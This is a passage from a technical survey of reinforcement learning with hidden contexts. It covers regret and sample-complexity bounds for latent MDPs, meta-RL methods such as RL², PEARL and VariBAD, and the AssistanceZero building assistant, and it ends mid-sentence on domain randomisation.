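The general construction has M contexts, M steps and A^M sequences. Kwon and colleagues then replace each step with a small tree of states, in which several actions together make up one larger choice among about SA/M options. They also make the final reward random, so that the right sequence is only slightly better than the others and the agent has to try each one many times. To come within ε of the optimal return, a learner then needs at least of the order of

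(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. The transitions in this example are deterministic within each context, and planning would be trivial for an agent that knew the models, since it would simply play the right sequence. The difficulty lies entirely in the learning.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of contexts but not with the length of the episode. Kwon and colleagues showed that roughly (SA)^M samples are also enough when the contexts are deterministic. Their learner repeats each action sequence about M log M times, often enough to see every outcome that any of the contexts can produce. If an action leads to different outcomes in the contexts that are still possible, the result is a revealing transition, which rules out at least one of them. This can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode, which limits the number of cases the learner has to explore.

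### Contexts revealed after the episode

The difficulty disappears if the environment reveals the context at the end of each episode. In a maze with a hidden goal, for example, the agent may find out afterwards where the goal was. It still needs memory to infer the context during the episode.

In the hidden-sequence example, an agent that learns afterwards that it was in context 1 knows that the action that stopped the episode was wrong, so it can find each right action separately. With six contexts and ten actions, at most nine actions can fail at each of the six steps, for a total of 54 failures in context 1. That context comes up in one episode out of six, so in the worst case the agent needs about 320 episodes on average, instead of 3 million.

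Kwon and colleagues turned this into a general algorithm called L-UCRL. It counts transitions separately for each context and estimates a model from the counts. It then adds a reward bonus to each state-action pair, with larger bonuses for pairs the agent has rarely visited in that context. A planner computes a policy for this optimistic model, and the agent follows it for one episode. The algorithm then uses the revealed context to decide which counts to update.

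The bonuses differ between contexts, so an agent that could see them could use them to work out the context. L-UCRL therefore treats them as hidden rewards, which count towards the return but do not change the belief. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret after K episodes of H steps is at most

H · S · √(M · A · H · K).

The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Regret is measured against the policy the planner would find if given the true models. The algorithm can use an approximate planner, but the planner's own errors don't count as regret.

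Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, removed most of the dependence on the horizon. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, their main regret term is of order

√(V · M · Γ · S · A · K),

where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action, and V is the largest variance of the return under any deterministic policy. The horizon enters only through logarithms. In a maze with 100 cells and 100 steps per episode, Γ is at most 4, and this term is at least 50 times smaller than L-UCRL's bound on the same reward scale, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Zhou and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(V·M·S·A·K). Even with labels, then, the regret has to grow with the square root of the number of contexts.

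A hint about the context at the start of an episode helps learning less than one might expect. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that receives a noisy hint before it acts, as a dialogue system might from a user's profile. If the agent ignores the hint while acting and uses it afterwards as a noisy label, its regret against the best policy that also ignores the hint grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes. Against the best policy that uses the hint, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order K^(2/3), unless K is exponential in the number of contexts. After a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000.

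The algorithm that achieves this rate first explores without using the hint and then exploits what it has learned. After n episodes of exploration, its model has an error of order 1/√n, so the total loss is roughly n + K/√n. This is smallest when n is of order K^(2/3).

### Guessing the labels

An agent that is never told the context can estimate it from its current models. At the end of an episode, it computes its belief over contexts and divides the episode's transitions among them in proportion. If the episode is 70 per cent likely to come from the first context, each transition adds 0.7 to that context's counts. The agent then re-estimates the models from the counts and uses them for the next episode. This is an online form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

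Kwon and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 7 contexts, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps, where most rewards were zero. They compared three versions of L-UCRL:

| How the agent obtains the context | Result |
|---|---|
| The environment reveals it after each episode | Converges to the optimal policy |
| EM, starting from approximately correct models | Performs as well as with revealed contexts |
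| EM, starting from random models | Settles on wrong models and a worse policy |

EM can get stuck because the guessed labels and the models depend on each other. If one initial model fits two contexts about equally well, EM can group episodes from both together. The averaged model then continues to fit both contexts, and more episodes don't correct the mistake.

With good initial models, the estimated probabilities converged more slowly when separation was smaller or episodes were shorter, but the policy improved steadily in every case. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a policy needs only accurate predictions of what will happen, and that models with somewhat different parameters can make nearly the same predictions.

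Kwon and colleagues' guarantee for EM requires good initial models, contexts that differ by at least δ at every state-action pair, and episodes longer than a threshold proportional to 1/δ⁴. To find the initial models, they used a predictive state representation, which describes a system by the probabilities of short future sequences instead of by hidden states. The learner can estimate these probabilities without knowing the contexts, and then sorts the predictions into one group per context.

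This step needed a lot of data even in a small problem. With 3 contexts, 7 states and 2 actions, Kwon and colleagues used a million episodes of 4 steps to learn the predictions and another 5,000 longer episodes for the grouping. The method still failed when δ was below 0.2. The main problem was that similar contexts make the estimated predictions numerically unstable. Longer episodes made the contexts easier to tell apart but did not fix this instability.

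### How long an episode must be

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, found nearly the shortest episodes that make learning feasible when contexts are well separated. Suppose that any two of L contexts have a separation of at least δ at every state-action pair. For a learner to come within ε of the optimal return with a polynomial number of episodes, the horizon must then be at least of order

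log(L/ε) / δ²,

where the logarithm is natural. For L = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, this is log(1,000)/0.04, or about 170 steps, constants aside. Halving δ would raise it to about 690, while doubling the number of contexts would add only 17 steps.

The threshold is roughly the time an agent needs to identify the context when it knows the models. To see why, consider two contexts that give the possible outcomes of an action probabilities p_i and q_i. The sum Σ_i √(p_i·q_i) measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, and at most √(1 − δ²) if their separation is at least δ. Over n steps the overlaps multiply, so the overlap of the two distributions over whole histories is at most

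(1 − δ²)^(n/2) ≤ e^(−δ²n/2).

An agent that picks the most probable of L contexts after n transitions is therefore wrong with probability at most L·e^(−δ²n/2). With the numbers above, this bound falls to 0.01 after 346 transitions, about twice the estimate that ignores constants. The real error may be much smaller. In the ten-step example, the overlap is 0.8 per step and 0.8⁹ = 0.13 after nine outcomes, but an agent that picks the context favoured by those outcomes is wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

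Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound by embedding an unseparated problem in a separated one. They start from contexts that are hard to learn, like those with the hidden action sequence, and split each into several copies. They then add a random signal to each step, with different signal probabilities in each copy. This separates all the copies, but the signals may still carry no information about which original context a copy came from.

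For example, let the signal be 0 or 1. The first original context has two equally likely copies, in which a 1 has probability 0.2 or 0.8. The second has three copies, in which a 1 has probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with weights 9/32, 7/16 and 9/32. Any two of the five copies have a separation of at least 0.1. But under both original contexts, the average probability is 0.5 for a 1 in one step, 0.34 for two 1s in two steps and 0.26 for three 1s in three steps. The original contexts therefore look identical for three steps and differ from the fourth. With more copies, Chen and colleagues make the difference negligible for any horizon below the threshold.

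Above the threshold, they give a learner that works without good initial models. It keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. From these it picks the model and policy with the highest predicted return, provided that the early part of an episode would identify the context under that model. It then follows an exploratory variant of this policy, adds the new episode to the data and removes models that no longer fit. It needs on the order of L²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

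The guarantee requires a horizon of at least (10·log(LS/(εδ)) + C)/δ² for some constant C. With 15 states and the numbers used above, the first term alone is about 2,800 steps, still well above 170. The corresponding figure for Kwon and colleagues' method, which has a factor of 1/δ⁴, is about 144,000 steps, ignoring constants.

Identifying the context once isn't always enough for learning. Chen and colleagues also studied problems in which the first N steps of any episode always reveal the context. If the horizon is at least 2N, a polynomial number of episodes suffices. If the horizon is 2N − n, a learner may need on the order of A^(n−1) episodes.

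The identification time also gives a planning method for known models. The planner works out the best action for every possible history of the first W steps, where W is long enough to identify the context. After that, the agent commits to the most probable context and follows its optimal memoryless policy. The planning time is of order

(SA)^W,

times a polynomial. Chen and colleagues proved that no general method can do much better, if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This is the widely held assumption that some logic problems with n variables take time exponential in n. The method is still far from practical for weakly separated contexts. With 15 states, 3 actions and the W of about 346 computed above, (SA)^W has more than 500 digits.

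A single number such as δ may not capture how hard contexts are to learn. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) compares two systems that each have four hidden states and the same minimum separation δ between them. The error bound is proportional to 1/δ² for one system and 1/δ⁶ for the other, so halving δ multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 64. The comparison shows that the arrangement of all the hidden states can matter as much as the distance between the closest two. The hidden state in these systems changes at every step, however, so the exponents don't carry over directly to a constant context.

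An agent in a contextual MDP usually needs many observations to identify the context, and its actions determine which ones it gets. In some other problems, each observation is enough to work out the hidden state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in those problems the agent can learn a decoder from observations to hidden states and then proceed as in an ordinary MDP. The resources this requires are polynomial in the number of hidden states.

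### Learning without separation

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first learner for general contextual MDPs whose data needs do not grow exponentially with the horizon. The learner does not assume that the contexts are well separated, so it also covers cases in which the agent can never identify the context.

An agent can determine the best policy without identifying the context, as long as it can predict how likely each history is under each policy. This holds even if two contexts remain hard to tell apart. The question is how much of a history the agent has to examine to get these predictions right.

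Suppose that there is one state and one action, and that each step gives a reward of 0 or 1. In one candidate model, two equally likely contexts give a reward with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In another, the probabilities are 0.9, in a context with prior 0.2, and 0.4, in a context with prior 0.8. The two models agree on single steps and on pairs of steps but not on triples:

| Event | First model | Second model |
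|---|---|---|
| Reward at one given step | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rewards at two given steps | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Rewards at three given steps | 0.185 | 0.197 |

A learner that recorded only how often pairs of rewards occurred could not tell the models apart, however many episodes it saw. Events of up to 2M − 1 steps are always enough to distinguish two models with M contexts each, so three steps are enough for two contexts. Together, the two models have at most 2M different reward probabilities. For any one of these, there is a polynomial of degree 2M − 1 that is zero at all the others. If the models agree on all events of up to 2M − 1 steps, they agree on the average of this polynomial, so that reward probability must have the same weight in both. This holds for every reward probability, so the models are identical.

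Kwon and colleagues extended this limit of 2M − 1 steps to contexts with many states and different dynamics. In their proof, each selected step removes at least one context of one of the two models from the comparison. The steps don't have to be consecutive. Their number doesn't depend on the length of the episode, so the data the learner needs doesn't grow exponentially with that length.

The algorithm, LMDP-OMLE, keeps a set of models that fit the data and repeats three steps:

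1. Find a memoryless policy for which two of the remaining models predict clearly different histories.
2. Collect new episodes with policies that switch between this policy and earlier ones at up to 2M − 1 points, sometimes taking a random action at the switch.
3. Remove the models that no longer fit.

The learner stops when the remaining models agree for every memoryless policy, and returns the optimal policy of any one of them. Kwon and colleagues proved that models that agree closely enough for all memoryless policies also agree for policies with memory. The learner can therefore find a policy that uses memory by testing only memoryless policies joined in segments.

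The price is an exponential cost in the number of contexts. The number of episodes is of order

(M⁴ · S⁶ · A⁴ · H⁷)^(2M−1) / ε²,

leaving out logarithms and some smaller factors. The learner has to try combinations of up to 2M − 1 segments, and small errors for memoryless policies can become large for policies with memory. With two contexts, two states, two actions and ten steps, the error can grow by a factor of about 8 billion, and the formula gives more than 10³³ episodes. The guarantee is therefore of theoretical interest only, and it does not limit the computing time.

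Every algorithm needs exponentially many episodes in some cases, because finding the hidden action sequence already takes about (SA/M)^M episodes. The two bounds differ greatly in their exponents. Kwon and colleagues leave open how far this gap can be narrowed, and whether a learner can also keep its regret low while it explores.

*TRAIL-IRL* (2026) uses a related argument in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from agents' behaviour what rewards they pursue. The data are unlabelled episodes from a mixture of agents. If two candidate mixtures give the same probabilities to all sequences up to a certain length, they do so for all longer sequences too. Episodes of finite length therefore contain enough information to identify the mixture, apart from how its components are named. This result assumes the probabilities are known exactly, so it does not establish how many episodes a learner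 needs to estimate them.

### Contexts that outlast an episode or change within one

If the same context continues over many episodes, the agent has to identify it only once. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) assumes that the agent learned all M models perfectly in training and then faces one of them for H test episodes. It also assumes that any two contexts can be told apart at some state-action pair. An earlier algorithm had a regret of order M² log H, now measured against the informed policy. This regret can grow logarithmically instead of linearly because the context stays the same between episodes.

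Mutti and Tamar proved that regret must grow at least linearly with M under this assumption. For instance, if each test rules out only one candidate, the agent may need M − 1 tests. Under stronger assumptions about how easily the contexts can be identified, they obtained regret that grows more slowly than M and still only logarithmically with H.

Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2026), in *C-IDS*, consider known models in which part of the ordinary state is hidden as well as the context. In their introductory example, a robot on a line of seven cells can use a step to sense where a detector is before it heads for a target. Their method rewards the agent for information about the context by maximising

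expected return + τ · (expected reduction in the entropy of the belief),

where τ sets the value of information. In each episode, the return that the agent expects to give up is then at most τ times the information it expects to gain. The total information about one of L contexts can't exceed log L, so over all episodes this sacrifice is at most τ·log L on average.

In tests where a robot had to find its position in a partly lit area, C-IDS identified the context faster and collected more reward than standard POMDP solvers. Shi and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but their proof assumes the context stays the same in every episode. If each episode had a new context, the agent would have to gather information about it again each time, and the limit of log L would apply to each episode separately.

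At the other extreme, the context may change while the agent is still learning about it. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) studies a bandit problem in which a hidden state changes randomly, regardless of the agent's actions. The regret after T rounds is at most of order T^(7/8), compared with T^(3/4) for a simplified version of the model. After 100 million rounds, these bounds differ by a factor of ten. There is no matching lower bound, and the larger exponent may be due to the method, which learns in separate stages.

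The proof assumes that the influence of the hidden state's starting value fades exponentially over time, which rules out a constant context. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the standard contextual MDP, whose context never changes.

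## 2016 to 2026: networks trained to infer or to remember

Hallak and colleagues' method and its successors build a separate model of each context. Since 2016, researchers have also trained neural networks to act in new contexts without such models. This requires only a way to sample contexts, such as a simulator with adjustable friction. The network trains on many of these contexts and learns to map the history so far to the next action. This approach is usually called meta-reinforcement learning, because slow learning across many contexts produces an agent that adapts quickly to a new one.

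Training adjusts the network's weights w to maximise

Σ_c p(c) · J_c(w),

where J_c(w) is the expected return in context c and the sampler supplies the prior p(c). The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the same sum over all history-dependent policies. A flexible enough network with the best possible weights would therefore be Bayes-optimal, though training may stop well short of that. Nobody has to compute a belief or solve the Bellman equation along the way.

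Researchers disagree about how much help the network needs. It can learn from reward alone and store whatever proves useful, or its designers can also train part of it to estimate the context explicitly, which is called task inference.

### Recurrent agents trained on reward alone

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its memory state, from each step to the next. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, let one context last for several episodes, which together make up a trial. A trial thus corresponds to a single episode of the standard contextual MDP. Training repeats the following steps:

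1. Draw a context from the prior and reset the memory state.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that equals 1 if an episode has just ended.
3. Let the network update its memory state and output a probability for each action.
4. When an episode ends, return the environment to an initial state but keep the memory state.
5. After n episodes, end the trial. Use the rewards from whole trials to adjust the weights, so that actions that led to high totals become more likely.

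After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts only by changing its memory state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the weight updates as slow learning and the memory changes as fast adaptation.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used nearly the same design. Their network received the last action and reward and, when the task required it, the time step or current observation. They reset its memory state whenever they drew a new context. They call the time between resets an episode, which Duan and colleagues call a trial. When they removed the reward from the inputs, the agent did no better than chance on any of their bandit tasks, which are problems with a single state and several actions, or arms.

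The method needs no exploration bonus, because exploring early can raise the total reward over a trial. Take the variant of the ten-step example in which "right" gives a reward with probability 0.55 in both contexts, and let each episode last one step. If the agent lost its memory after every episode, training would favour "right". Now suppose each trial has two episodes and the agent's memory lasts through both. Trying "left" first and switching only if it fails gives an expected total reward of 1.115, compared with 1.10 for going right twice. Training therefore reinforces starting with "left", even though it has a lower expected reward in the first episode.

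Duan and colleagues compared their agent with hand-designed algorithms on bandits and on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. These are average total rewards:

| Problem | RL² | Posterior sampling | Best hand-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 (upper confidence bound) |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 76.7 | 82.8 (Gittins index) |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 427.2 | 463.7 (Gittins index) |
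| Random MDP, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 138.1 | 150.2 (exploration bonus) |
| Random MDP, 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,939.5 | 1,973.9 (optimistic posterior sampling) |

The trained agent did best in short trials. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten episodes are too few to estimate a whole MDP, and that their agent had learned to start exploiting sooner than the other algorithms. It fell behind in long trials. To find out why, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for bandits with an infinite horizon and discounting. The imitating network matched the index even with 50 arms and 500 pulls, so the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

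Wang and colleagues obtained a similar ranking on bandits with two arms and 100 pulls. Their agent lost less reward than posterior sampling and the upper-confidence-bound method, but more than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run may have done worse. They also trained agents on arms whose success probabilities add up to 1, as in the ten-step example. Pulling one arm then also gives information about the other, which general-purpose bandit algorithms don't use.

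### PEARL: sampling a guess about the context

In task inference, a separate part of the network, the encoder, turns the history into an estimate of the context. The estimate is usually a probability distribution over a short vector z. This vector doesn't have to match any physical quantity, because the network learns its own representation of contexts during training.

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced a method called PEARL. Its encoder looks at each transition separately and outputs a normal distribution over z with mean μ_n and variance σ_n². It then multiplies the N distributions together, which gives another normal distribution with

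1/σ² = Σ_n 1/σ_n² and μ = σ² · Σ_n μ_n/σ_n².

For example, if one transition gives an estimate with mean 1 and variance 1, and another gives an estimate with mean 3 and variance 0.5, the combined estimate has mean 2.33 and variance 0.33. The more precise estimate gets more weight, and the order of the transitions doesn't matter.

The product resembles the exact posterior but, as You and Kurniawati point out, has no separate factor for the prior. Each of the N factors therefore has to contain the Nth root of the prior. The correct factor for a given transition changes as N grows, but the encoder's output for that transition stays the same.

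PEARL explores by posterior sampling. It draws a new z for each episode and acts on that one guess until the episode ends, which helps when rewards are rare. In one test, a robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close to the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average, while a version that used a single estimate of z instead of a distribution failed to solve the task.

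The encoder learns from the errors of the critic, a network that predicts future rewards from the state, the action and z. A penalty keeps the distribution over z close to a standard normal, so that z carries only useful information. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder on the critic's errors worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards.

PEARL is also off-policy, meaning the agent can learn from stored experience collected by earlier versions of its policy. The policy and critic train on all the stored data, but the encoder receives only recent data, which are more like what the agent will encounter in a new context. On six simulated walking and running tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training steps than earlier methods, including RL². On five of the six, its final performance was 50 to 100 per cent higher.

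Much of this gain probably comes from reusing data. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the encoder with a recurrent network on one of the tasks, the agent performed comparably but trained more slowly. When they also trained the policy and critic on whole trajectories instead of unordered transitions, performance fell steeply.

### VariBAD: acting on the whole belief

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, gave the policy the entire approximate belief instead of a sample from it. Their method has three parts:

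- The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the history up to time t and outputs a normal distribution q_t(z), the approximate belief.
- The decoder takes a value of z, a state and an action, and predicts the next state and reward.
- The policy takes the current state together with the mean and spread of q_t, and chooses an action.

The policy's input is thus a learned version of the augmented state. The policy can explore while q_t is broad and exploit once q_t has narrowed.

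The encoder and decoder train together. At each time t, they maximise

E[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1}),

where z is drawn from q_t and τ contains all states and rewards of the trial, including those after time t. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it penalises changes to the belief that the predictions don't justify. The starting belief q₀ is a standard normal distribution. The expression is a form of the evidence lower bound, a standard substitute for the probability of the data when that probability is too hard to compute.

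Training uses recorded trials, so future transitions are available as targets. Predicting them requires the encoder to infer what is in places the agent has not yet visited. In a grid with one hidden goal, for instance, each empty cell the agent finds should raise the predicted chance of a reward in the unvisited cells.

The full objective adds the expected return to these terms, with a weight λ that balances the two. In their experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy separately and didn't let the return affect the encoder. This made training faster and kept the two objectives from interfering with each other. A trained agent doesn't use the decoder, but training without the decoder and its objective would reduce VariBAD to a recurrent agent like RL².

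### Two ways to explore the same grid

An agent that acts on a sampled guess searches differently from one that acts on a whole belief. Zintgraf and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, where the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The reward is −0.1 for each step off the goal and 1 for each step on it. After 15 steps the agent restarts in the corner, but the goal stays where it was.

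An agent that uses posterior sampling picks one possible goal cell and takes the shortest route there. If the cell is empty, it picks another remaining cell, and it often crosses cells it has already searched. The Bayes-optimal agent plans a route that covers the unsearched cells efficiently. The Bayes-optimal agent matches the informed policy from the second episode on and VariBAD from the third, while posterior sampling needs about six episodes. The posterior-sampling agent in this comparison had the exact posterior, so its losses came entirely from how it used its belief.

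In a smaller example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be one or two cells to the left or right. An agent that plans with the whole belief searches one side completely and then the other, so it reaches the goal after 1, 2, 5 or 6 steps, or 3.5 on average. An agent that samples one possible goal cell at a time and walks to it may turn back before it has finished a side. It might try the near right, near left, far right and far left in turn, which can take ten steps. Averaged over all the orders it might sample, it needs 3.75 steps. With more cells, it has more opportunities to turn back too early.

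On four simulated locomotion tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. RL² trained more slowly and less stably than VariBAD, and got less reward on the task where a cheetah-like robot has to discover whether to run forwards or backwards. PEARL performed well only from the third episode. Rakelly and colleagues had measured PEARL after two episodes of data collection, so the two papers' rankings reflect different goals. PEARL's more efficient training makes it attractive for an agent that may practise in each new context, but VariBAD or RL² works better when the first episode counts.

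### The dispute over explicit inference

Task inference gives the encoder a training target at every step, whereas a recurrent agent must learn both what to remember and how to act from a noisy total return. The learned belief is also easier to inspect. In the grid, VariBAD's decoder predicted no reward in cells the agent had visited, and the spread of the belief fell almost to zero once the agent found the goal.

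Methods that infer the context need additional networks, losses and settings to tune. Some also need a description of the true context during training. That description can leave out something the policy needs, or it can include details that don't affect the best action but that the network is still trained to predict.

For several years, papers on specialised methods reported that plain recurrent agents performed poorly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argued in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that this was largely because the agents were poorly implemented. They tuned a recurrent agent for each benchmark and compared it with six specialised methods on 21 environments. The recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher returns on 18 of them. In 11 of the 21, the hidden quantity is a constant context, such as a goal direction or a friction coefficient.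 Most of the others hide part of a robot's position or velocity, or delay its rewards.

The recurrent agent did better than VariBAD on semicircle navigation, navigation in an unknown wind and the cheetah's running-direction task. It did worse when a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot had to run in an unknown direction. Ni and colleagues attribute these worse results partly to their off-policy training, because off-policy methods also did worse on these two tasks when the agent could see the direction.

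Individual design choices had large effects on performance. Both the policy and the critic need memory, and when they shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn two simple tasks. Adding past rewards to the inputs raised the return of a walking robot with hidden velocities from 982 to 1,345. For an ant with hidden velocities, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised the return from 311 to 2,124. Earlier comparisons may therefore reflect the quality of the baseline as much as the value of explicit inference.

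Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, considered this evidence inconclusive because Ni and colleagues had tested only one task-inference method made for meta-reinforcement learning and had tuned their own agent more than the others. Beck and colleagues gave every method the same amount of tuning. They also gave the recurrent agent a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork uses the memory state to set the weights of the policy network, which then takes the current state as input. A plain recurrent agent instead feeds every memory state into the same policy network.

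| Environment | Hidden context | Highest final return |
|---|---|---|
| Three grid worlds | Goal cell | Recurrent hypernetwork |
| Cheetah and ant, direction | Direction to run | Recurrent hypernetwork, by a wide margin |
| Cheetah, velocity | Target speed | Recurrent hypernetwork, by a small margin |
| Walker | 65 physical parameters | Task inference, by a small margin |
| Sixteen Minecraft rooms | Colour signal shown at the start | Recurrent hypernetwork |

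Beck and colleagues designed one of the grid worlds to favour task inference by showing the agent the goal only on the first step of each episode. Task inference directly trains the memory to keep such information, but the recurrent hypernetwork still learned fastest. On the standard grid, adding a task-inference loss to the hypernetwork's training lowered its return.

However, the plain recurrent agent was weak on the locomotion tasks, partly because its policy received the current state only through the memory state. Feeding the state directly to the policy as well helped, but the hypernetwork still did better on most tasks. The hypernetwork also needed an initialisation that makes the policy ignore the history at the start of training. These results come from three training runs per method, or four in Minecraft, where the only method compared with it was VariBAD with a hypernetwork.

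A recurrent agent can therefore get strong results on these benchmarks without explicit inference, but its performance then depends heavily on its tuning and design, including the choice of memory architecture.

### Exact updates and planning over learned beliefs

Newer work tries to make explicit inference more accurate. VariBAD's encoder only approximates the posterior, and its training objective is only a bound. In December 2025, You and Kurniawati avoided both approximations with their linear model, called GLiBRL. In the simplest case, the reward is r = θ·φ plus noise, where θ is the hidden context and φ is a number that a neural network computes from the transition. If the belief about θ has mean M and precision Ξ (the inverse of the variance, relative to the noise), then a new transition changes them to

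Ξ′ = Ξ + φ² and M′ = (Ξ·M + φ·r) / Ξ′.

If M = 0 and Ξ = 1 initially, a transition with φ = 2 and r = 3 gives Ξ′ = 5 and M′ = 1.2. A transition with φ = 0 leaves the belief about θ unchanged. The full model has many such features, and it also predicts the next state and infers the noise level. It has an exact formula for the probability of the data, so the network that computes φ can train directly on that probability.

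You and Kurniawati compared GLiBRL with eight other methods on simulated locomotion and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. On locomotion, GLiBRL matched or outperformed RL² and VariBAD with a tenth of their training steps. Part of this advantage comes from off-policy training, which those two methods didn't use in the comparison. GLiBRL's return was also up to 1.8 times that of PEARL, which did train off-policy and for the same number of steps as GLiBRL.

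On Meta-World, agents train on 10 or 45 tasks and are then tested on five new ones. GLiBRL had the highest average success rate in both versions, though an older method that adapts by taking further gradient steps ranked slightly better per task in the 10-task version.

GLiBRL's policy receives only the mean of the belief, because adding the variances made training unstable. The inference is exact, but the policy has no measure of how uncertain the estimate is. In the inspection example, that uncertainty determines whether an inspection is worthwhile.

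De Vries and colleagues kept an approximate belief but used it for planning. Their method, VariBASeD (2026), simulates a set of possible futures, called particles, before each action. Each particle carries a state and a belief. At every simulated step, the planner does the following:

1. Draw an action, a reward and a next state for each particle.
2. Let the encoder update each particle's belief.
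3. Draw candidate contexts from that belief, and give more weight to those that explain the simulated transition well.
4. Weight the particles by their rewards and predicted future returns, then copy the promising ones and drop the others.

The third step partly corrects the encoder's errors. The surviving actions guide the agent and become training targets for its policy. Guez and colleagues' tree search, by contrast, doesn't update the belief within a simulation.

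More planning helped in a grid world with uncertain rewards, where the planner used 8, 16 or 32 particles and looked one, two or four steps ahead. When the task was to find the maximum of an unknown function, extra particles made performance slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suspect that using few particles adds useful randomness there. Their recurrent baseline, a version of RL², didn't learn either task, and they acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how planning compares with a well-tuned recurrent agent.

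### A person's building goal as the context

The hidden context can also be what another person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a Minecraft-like world from a plan that only the person can see. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 whenever either does so incorrectly. The plan is fixed throughout an episode, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The person's actions are evidence of the plan because the person knows it, like the informed demonstrator in the ten-step example.

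Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns from returns alone. The assistants worked with a simulated person that imitated human players. A recurrent assistant built none of the house, and one without memory built 2.2 per cent of it.

The rewards partly explain this failure. If a block belongs in an empty place with probability p, the expected reward for placing it there is 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Early in training the assistant's guesses are mostly wrong, so it mainly learns to do nothing. It then has little chance to learn which guesses would have been right. The returns are also noisy because they include the rewards from the person's own actions.

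AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its recurrent network reads the history and has four outputs: action probabilities, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a prediction of what the person plans to build. The plan prediction gives a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. These 11,000 numbers replace a belief over all possible plans, but they don't capture how the block at one location depends on the blocks at others.

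A tree search uses the predictions to compare actions. For each simulated action, the predicted plan gives the expected reward and the predicted human action gives the next state. The network then trains to reproduce the search's choices. It also trains on the true plan and the person's actual behaviour, so this method, unlike PPO, requires past episodes to be labelled with their context.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Building actions by the simulated person |
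|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| Recurrent PPO | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with an extra loss for placing correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| AssistanceZero without search after training | 27.3% | 158 |

Search improves what the network learns, and the last row shows that the trained network keeps its advantage without search while the assistant is working. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicit inference, because AssistanceZero also has search and access to the true plans during training. Memory alone was not enough, since the PPO assistant failed even though it has recurrent memory, as AssistanceZero does.

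Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant with human players. They had trained it with a more realistic simulated person. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. When a participant removed one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the others. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

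## 2017 to 2026: what memory is worth in practice

Most comparisons of agents with and without memory take place in simulation, where the designer chooses the contexts. Real robots are a harder test because nobody knows exactly which context they are in.

Reinforcement learning on a physical robot is slow and wears out the hardware, so engineers usually train in a simulator. But simulated friction, masses and delays never quite match the real ones, and a policy that relies on the simulator's exact behaviour may fail on the robot. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters from chosen ranges at the start of each episode and keeps most of them fixed until the episode ends. The policy doesn't receive their values, so training is a contextual MDP with a hidden context, and the ranges define the prior. The real robot is another context, which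 the engineers hope resembles some of those in training.

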